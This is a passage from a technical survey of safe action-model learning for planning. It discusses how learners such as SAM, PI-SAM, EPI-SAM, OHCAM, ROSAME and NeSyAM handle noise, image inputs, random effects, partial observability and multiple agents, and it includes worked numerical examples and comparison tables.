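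Suppose ε is 0.1 and α is 0.5. After the wrong reading above, the hypothesis that open-door requires the key has a score of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while the hypothesis that it requires nothing has a score of 1. If the robot then tries the door three times without the key and fails, the score of the no-requirement hypothesis drops to 0.1³ = 0.001, and the correct hypothesis scores 50 times higher. Without those failures, the correct hypothesis would still score lower. A safe learner has no failed actions to learn from, so it cannot recover from noise in this way.

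Jewett and colleagues report that OHCAM's models solved substantially more tasks than other learners' models in six benchmark domains, even with noisy observations. They also tested OHCAM on a robot arm. They list Conditional-SAM, the safe learner for conditional effects, among the methods that do not tolerate noise.

### Learning from images

Traces made from images are likely to contain wrong values, because a neural network predicts which facts each image shows. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces* introduced ROSAME, which accepts a probability for each fact instead of a definite value and can be trained together with the image network. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) looks for the action model and network that together make the images most likely.

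Kikaj and colleagues compared their system, NeSyAM, with ROSAME-I, the image-based version of ROSAME. They assume that the actions are known, that the first image is unobstructed, and that a complete description of the final state is available. Their six domains contain 191 possible pairs of an action and a fact. In 90 of these, the fact is a precondition or an effect of the action, and in the other 101 it plays no role. The table shows how many pairs each system classified correctly, averaged over three runs:

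| Images | NeSyAM, 90 relevant pairs | ROSAME-I, 90 relevant pairs | NeSyAM, 101 irrelevant pairs | ROSAME-I, 101 irrelevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 90.0 | 87.0 | 28.3 | 96.3 |
| Random parts hidden | 88.3 | 61.3 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | 89.3 | 68.0 | 24.3 | 59.0 |

NeSyAM found nearly all the real preconditions and effects even when parts of the images were hidden. But when nothing was hidden, it assigned a role to about 73 of the 101 irrelevant pairs. Kikaj and colleagues point out that false effects make a model predict the wrong next state. A model can therefore be unsafe even if it includes every real precondition and effect.

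They trace many of these errors to facts that were true before and after every recorded use of an action. ROSAME-I is biased towards treating such facts as preconditions, as SAM does, whereas NeSyAM has no such bias.

A safe learner could use an image network if it masked every value the network predicted with low confidence. The guarantee would then depend on how often the network's high-confidence predictions are wrong, which someone would have to measure on images like those in the traces.

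### Random effects and missing values

PI-SAM and EPI-SAM still require deterministic effects, and Le and colleagues leave random ones to future work.

EPI-SAM's inferences fail when effects are random. If the lamp is lit after one opening and dark after another, EPI-SAM infers that open-door does not affect the lamp. But if the sensor is worn, open-door may have lit the lamp the first time and failed to do so the second. EPI-SAM also relies on this inference in the proofs by contradiction it uses to delete preconditions.

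SAM+ seems easier to adapt, since it could count only the transitions that show a fluent's value both before and after the action. This works if the masking is independent of the outcome. Otherwise SAM+ would not be safe, although PI-SAM still is. Suppose the lamp comes on in 9,000 of 10,000 dark openings, and the recorder fails to record the lamp's value after half of those 9,000. The learner then counts 4,500 successes in 5,500 openings. At the error level used earlier (δ′ = 0.0005), its interval would run from 0.79 to 0.85, which excludes the true value of 0.9.

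A cautious learner could allow for every possible value of the missing results. If the lamp stayed off in all 4,500 openings with a missing result, it came on 45% of the time, and if it came on in all of them, it came on 90% of the time. Adding the sampling error gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.92, which is valid whatever caused the results to be missing. But more traces would hardly narrow the interval, because most of its width comes from the missing results.

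The combination is harder still if the traces never show part of the state. Researchers model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on a hidden state. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) proves that two POMDPs with different dynamics can produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does.

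Their example has three states in a row. The action "reset" moves the system to the left end, "sense" leaves it where it is, and both reveal only whether the system was at the left end. The action "float" moves the system at random and reveals nothing. The next table gives the probabilities for "float" in two such systems. The second system's probabilities come from the transformation in their proof, with its states matched to those of the first.

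| Current state | System A: next state left, middle, right | System B: next state left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.400, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.526, 0.074 |
| Middle | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| Right | 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

System B reaches the middle more often from the left end but returns from there less often, and the two differences cancel out. The chance of being at the left end two floats after starting there is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41 in system A and 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475 ≈ 0.41 in system B. The observation probabilities also match for every other sequence of actions, so a learner could not distinguish the systems even with infinitely many observations.

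The effect on a safe learner depends on the goal. If the goal concerns only observations, the difference doesn't matter, because both systems predict the same observations. If the goal is to be in the middle, a single float from the left end succeeds with probability 0.50 in one system and 0.526 in the other. The highest success probability a safe learner could then guarantee is 0.50, however much data it had.

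The theorem does not rule out safe learning from traces with occasional gaps, since those traces sometimes show every fluent. Shaw and colleagues also give a method that learns the dynamics between groups of states that look alike, and recovers the complete model if every state can be told apart by its observations. But the method needs an agent that explores at random and can get from any state to any other. A safe learner cannot count on either condition, because a random action may be impossible or may do something no later action can undo, such as smashing a vase.

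Another approach is to predict observations without identifying the hidden states. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) studies policies that depend only on the last m steps. It bounds the prediction error from ignoring earlier steps by (1 − ρ)^(m−1), where ρ depends on the system. If ρ is 0.5, using eight steps keeps this error below 0.01. But with five actions and two possible observations, there are 100 million possible eight-step histories, so the traces may contain little or no data on most of them.

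### Several agents and missing values

When several agents act and values are missing, the learner may not know which agent caused a change or when it happened. Suppose the lamp is dark at the start. One robot opens the door while another sweeps, and the lamp's value is missing after this step. Then one robot enters while another presses a switch, and the lamp is lit at the end. Any of the four actions could have lit it. With four agents and a gap of three steps, there can be 12 candidate actions.

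EPI-SAM and MA-SAM both express such uncertainty as IsEff clauses, so a learner could combine the two algorithms by listing every action in the gap as a candidate. MA-SAM's safety argument also holds if the algorithm skips missing values, because skipping them never makes it delete a real precondition or add a false clause.

Macro actions would often not help with gaps, because the candidate actions may be impossible to perform in the same step. In the example, open-door requires a shut door and enter requires an open one, so no macro action can contain both. A conformant planner, which EPI-SAM already uses, could instead plan the actions one after the other.

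Le and colleagues note that this combination becomes harder if effects are conditional, because EPI-SAM can then no longer analyse each fluent separately. If open-door lights the lamp only when the power is on, and the power's value is missing, the learner cannot interpret a change in the lamp without also working out which actions affected the power. Mordoch and colleagues avoid the problem in Conditional-SAM by assuming complete, noise-free traces, and leave relaxing that assumption to future work.

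Interference between agents need not cause this difficulty. If an effect depends only on which other actions occur in the same step, the learner can always tell from the trace whether the condition was met, because only fluent values are missing. It can still analyse each fluent separately, but must consider more possible effects.

### Several agents and random effects

If effects are random, an action that can light the lamp may sometimes leave it dark, so MA-SAM can no longer use a dark lamp to rule out an action. It therefore loses its main way of finding out which agent caused a change. Suppose the lamp comes on in 75% of the steps in which one robot opens the door and another presses the switch. This would happen if each action independently lit the lamp with probability 0.5, but also if one action lit it with probability 0.75 and the other never did.

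Traces of one action alone can help estimate the other's effect. If open-door and press-switch independently turn on the lamp with probabilities p and q, the lamp stays dark with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) when both are taken. If it comes on in 500 of 1,000 steps with open-door alone and in 750 of 1,000 with both, the estimate for q is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Errors in both measurements affect this estimate. With SAM+'s formula at the same error level as before, the interval for q runs from 0.28 to 0.67, about three times as wide as the interval from 1,000 presses of the switch alone.

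The calculation is wrong if the two actions do not work independently, for example because both depend on the same loose fuse. A more cautious learner would apply SAM+ to whole joint actions, as SAMoJA does with SAM. This requires no assumption about how the agents' actions combine, but SAM+'s bound grows with the square of the number of actions. Four agents with five actions each have 1,295 joint actions instead of 20 individual ones, which multiplies a bound already in the quadrillions by more than 4,000.
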